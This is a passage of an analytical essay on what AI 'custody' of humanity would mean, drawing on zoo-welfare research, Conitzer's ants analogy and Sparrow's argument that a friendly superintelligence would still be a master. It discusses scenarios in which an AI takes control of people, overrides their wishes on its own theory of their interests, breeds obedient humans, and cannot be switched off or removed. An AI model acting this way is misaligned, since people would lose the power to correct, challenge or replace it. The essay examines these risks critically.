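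Keepers generally try to meet the needs they know about, so the needs still unmet will naturally include many surprises. These surprises don't show that the most important needs are always ones keepers don't suspect, and they are little evidence of how many needs an AI would miss after reading everything that people have written about themselves.

Zoos also fail to meet needs they understand well. Browning and Veit report that guidelines recommend keeping hippos in groups of at least five, but only 34% of North American zoos housed more than two. The main obstacle there is limited housing, which an AI with more resources could overcome.

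A more serious doubt is that being given something does not replace the activity of getting it. Healthy parrots took part of their food from pipes that made them work for it, even though their bowls were full. Refugees gained more from a small job than from being given the same amount of money. A keeper who checked only whether everyone had enough food and money would not notice in either case that this activity was missing.

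Tegmark's dictator partly allows for this. People in the traditional sector do real farming, although they would not starve if the harvest failed. In a sector devoted to learning, people can ask the AI to lead them close to a discovery and let them make it themselves. This is rather like giving a parrot a whole nut instead of a shelled one. It is uncertain whether people would enjoy rediscovering what the AI already knows, because the refugee trial did not test a task that people knew was pointless.

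### When people cannot understand the options

Asking people might also fail because the AI has options that they can't understand. Conitzer explores this problem through an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on AI ethics. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, and writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve the ants in different ways.

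In one memoir, the humans may give the ants only information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus spreads through the colonies. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies still collapse.

Giving the humans more freedom causes different problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on huge farms and release them beside the nests to spear them. Humans who treat the ant hill as sacred spread through the galaxy to protect it, but never let the ants live in any other way. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies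 develop rapidly.

Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be very different from real ants. An AI keeper could face the same difficulty with people. It might withhold much help if it did only what they understood and asked for, but if it acted on its own theory of what they would want, it would no longer be following their actual wishes.

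The analogy holds only if the gap between AI and people is as wide as the gap between people and ants. Conitzer lists several ways it might not be. AI might end up only moderately ahead, so that people could follow its reasoning with effort and help. Or it might surpass people at everything except knowing what it is like to be human, and so might still need to learn about that from them.

Even if the gap between AI and people were very wide, people would still understand company, work and having a say in their day. The warning from the ants applies more to decisions such as whether to redesign human bodies than to everyday care.

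### What an AI might have that zoos lack

Zoos are short of space, money and knowledge, but an advanced AI might have plenty of each. Zoo failures caused by these shortages, such as keeping two hippos where there should be five, are therefore poor evidence about how people would fare in AI custody.

Failures that come from the keeper's purpose are much more relevant. Browning and Veit note that zoos often give animals too few places to hide because visitors want to see them, although many species strongly prefer to stay hidden. A richer zoo with the same purpose might build a larger enclosure and still provide too few hiding places. The equivalent for people would be an AI that provided generously for everyone but watched them all the time.

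The analogy also leaves out that people would know they were being kept, and they might object to that even if they were comfortable.

Browning and Veit point out that prisoners face punishment and deliberate unpleasantness, which a well-run zoo does not impose. Results from prisons may therefore exaggerate the harm a kind keeper would do, whereas results from animals may understate it.

### Choices that a keeper would have to make

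The table applies the evidence to the main choices in designing AI custody. An inference counts as strong if it rests on a good randomised trial in people, weak if it rests on small experiments, comparisons between existing groups or animal research, and speculative if no study has tested anything close to it.

| Choice | What the evidence favours | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Finished goods or real tasks | Useful work for adults who want it | Strong |
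| Assigned or chosen company, for infants | A steady caregiver | Strong |
| Assigned or chosen company, for adults | Companions they choose, and privacy | Weak |
| Room to roam or freedom to move on | Freedom to move between different places | Weak |
| Fixed or changing surroundings | Changes that people control or can predict | Weak |
| Exit or none | An exit that people are able to use | Speculative |
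| Selection of compliant people, or none | No influence by the keeper over who has children | Speculative |

The refugee trial lasted only eight weeks, so the case for useful work is less certain over a lifetime. To provide such work, an AI that can do every job better than people can would have to leave some jobs to them, but they may realise that it could have done the work itself. Raising children, looking after friends and governing a community may be partial exceptions, because people often care who does these things as well as how well they are done.

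Infants need a steady caregiver, but it is unclear whether an AI could be one. The Bucharest trial compared human families with institutions that had too few human staff, so it can't show how a child would respond to an attentive machine. Hinton's picture of AI as a mother, taken literally, goes beyond this evidence.

For adults, being able to leave a group may matter as much as being able to join one. Browning and Veit note that captive animals may have to live with incompatible companions and can't move to another group, as many would in the wild. Even if an AI matched people perfectly at first, it would still need to let them leave if they changed their minds.

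Even a very powerful keeper could not give everyone a private range if it were limited to the Earth. There are about 149 million square kilometres of land, which is less than two hectares for each of some eight billion people. But people could share large regions and travel between them, as many do now. The carnivore research gives some reason to think that moving between places matters more than the size of the enclosure, though it concerns pacing in a few species and may not apply to people.

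Changing surroundings could help people who get bored, but the changes should not take control away from them. Some zoos rotate animals through several exhibits. Moving people to a new home every few months would likewise give them novelty, but many would hate it. The nursing-home experiments suggest a keeper should at least announce changes in advance and be careful about taking back choices people already have.

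Being able to leave would protect people against a keeper's mistakes, because they could go even if nobody understood what was wrong, though no study has isolated this effect. They would also need to be able to live outside. Browning and Veit report that captive animals may lose the ability to act independently, and that training before release helps them survive in the wild. People who had always depended on an AI might likewise need skills, land and tools before they could live without it. Leaving would protect them very little if the same AI controlled everything outside.

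Letting people leave would also make it harder to judge how well custody worked. If the people who disliked it left, those who stayed would be more content than the original group. An accurate assessment would have to include how the people who left had felt.

Selection could also happen through births, for instance if the AI allowed obedient people to have more children. If this selection were as weak as in the earlier example of calm zoo animals, average obedience would take about 14 generations to rise by one standard deviation, or about 400 years at 28 years per generation. Rewards, upbringing or genetic engineering could make people obedient much sooner. The AI in *AI 2027* uses genetic engineering to produce its approving creatures, but their contentment would not show whether the arrangement suited ordinary people.

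### Whether freedom matters in itself

So far, freedom has mattered mainly for what it brings, such as work, company or a change of scene. Philosophers call this instrumental value. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself. Browning and Veit use this distinction to ask what captive animals lose.

If freedom is valuable only for what it brings, a keeper could in principle make up for its loss by providing all of those things, but would have to know what they are. Browning and Veit point out that an animal's interests may change and that keepers may not be able to identify them all, so letting the animal choose is often the best way to meet them. This is a reason for even a well-meaning AI to leave people a great deal of freedom.

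There is some evidence that animals value control itself. Monkeys that could operate a light switch turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high, so they were not simply seeking a brighter or darker room. Rats and mice gave similar results. But the monkeys may have liked the change rather than the control.

People can also value freedom in a way that probably few animals can, because they can plan their lives, revise those plans and want to make the decisions themselves. Browning and Veit think that most animals lack this ability, and that a varied enclosure with real choices can satisfy the simpler kind of control that animals seem to want. They accept that the case for freedom having intrinsic value is more convincing for humans. An enclosure that meets an animal's needs could therefore still be bad for a person.

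Browning and Veit discuss a story from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* in which aliens kidnap a human couple and put them on display. The aliens tell the couple that they have a large investment to manage and can collect it when they return to Earth. The couple work hard at it and celebrate their gains. Many readers feel that something is wrong with this life even though the couple enjoy it. Browning and Veit are not sure that such stories prove that human welfare requires freedom, since people might value freedom for other reasons.

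The protector god raises the same question, because it makes some of the decisions while letting people feel in control. Someone who cares only about how life feels may find it the best of Tegmark's three AIs, but someone who wants to really be in charge may prefer the dictator, since it at least lets people know who makes the rules.

### A kind master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even excellent treatment would leave people unfree. He draws on fellow philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. The power itself makes people unfree, even if nobody ever uses it. For example, a pet may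 run all over the house, but only while its owner allows it.

Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would be a benevolent dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively challenge it. A democratic government has to justify its decisions, and citizens can remove it if they are not convinced. People could not remove a superintelligent AI that could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

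Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under an AI that could harm them if it ever wanted to, even if developers could guarantee that it never would want to. He accepts that this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom. A design that made it impossible for the AI to want to harm anyone might solve the problem, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and warns that it could also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

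The same objection applies to Hinton's comparison with a mother. A human mother has great power over her baby, but relatives and courts can step in, and the baby grows up. An AI might answer to nobody, and the people in its care might never become independent of it.

Sparrow's argument is about people's status, so evidence that they were healthy and happy could not refute it. Readers who value freedom only as a means to other things have little reason to accept his conclusion. The argument also depends on how powerful the AI is. If people could still switch the AI off or replace it, they would have the kind of check he thinks freedom requires. He allows that people might, in some circumstances, have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards the prospect as a threat.

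Part of Sparrow's argument should concern even readers who care only about welfare. He expects people who depend on an AI's goodwill to try to please it, much as dogs try to please their owners, so they might tell it they were content when they were not. The hopeful argument relies on the AI learning what people need by asking them, but the more power it had over them, the less it could trust their answers.
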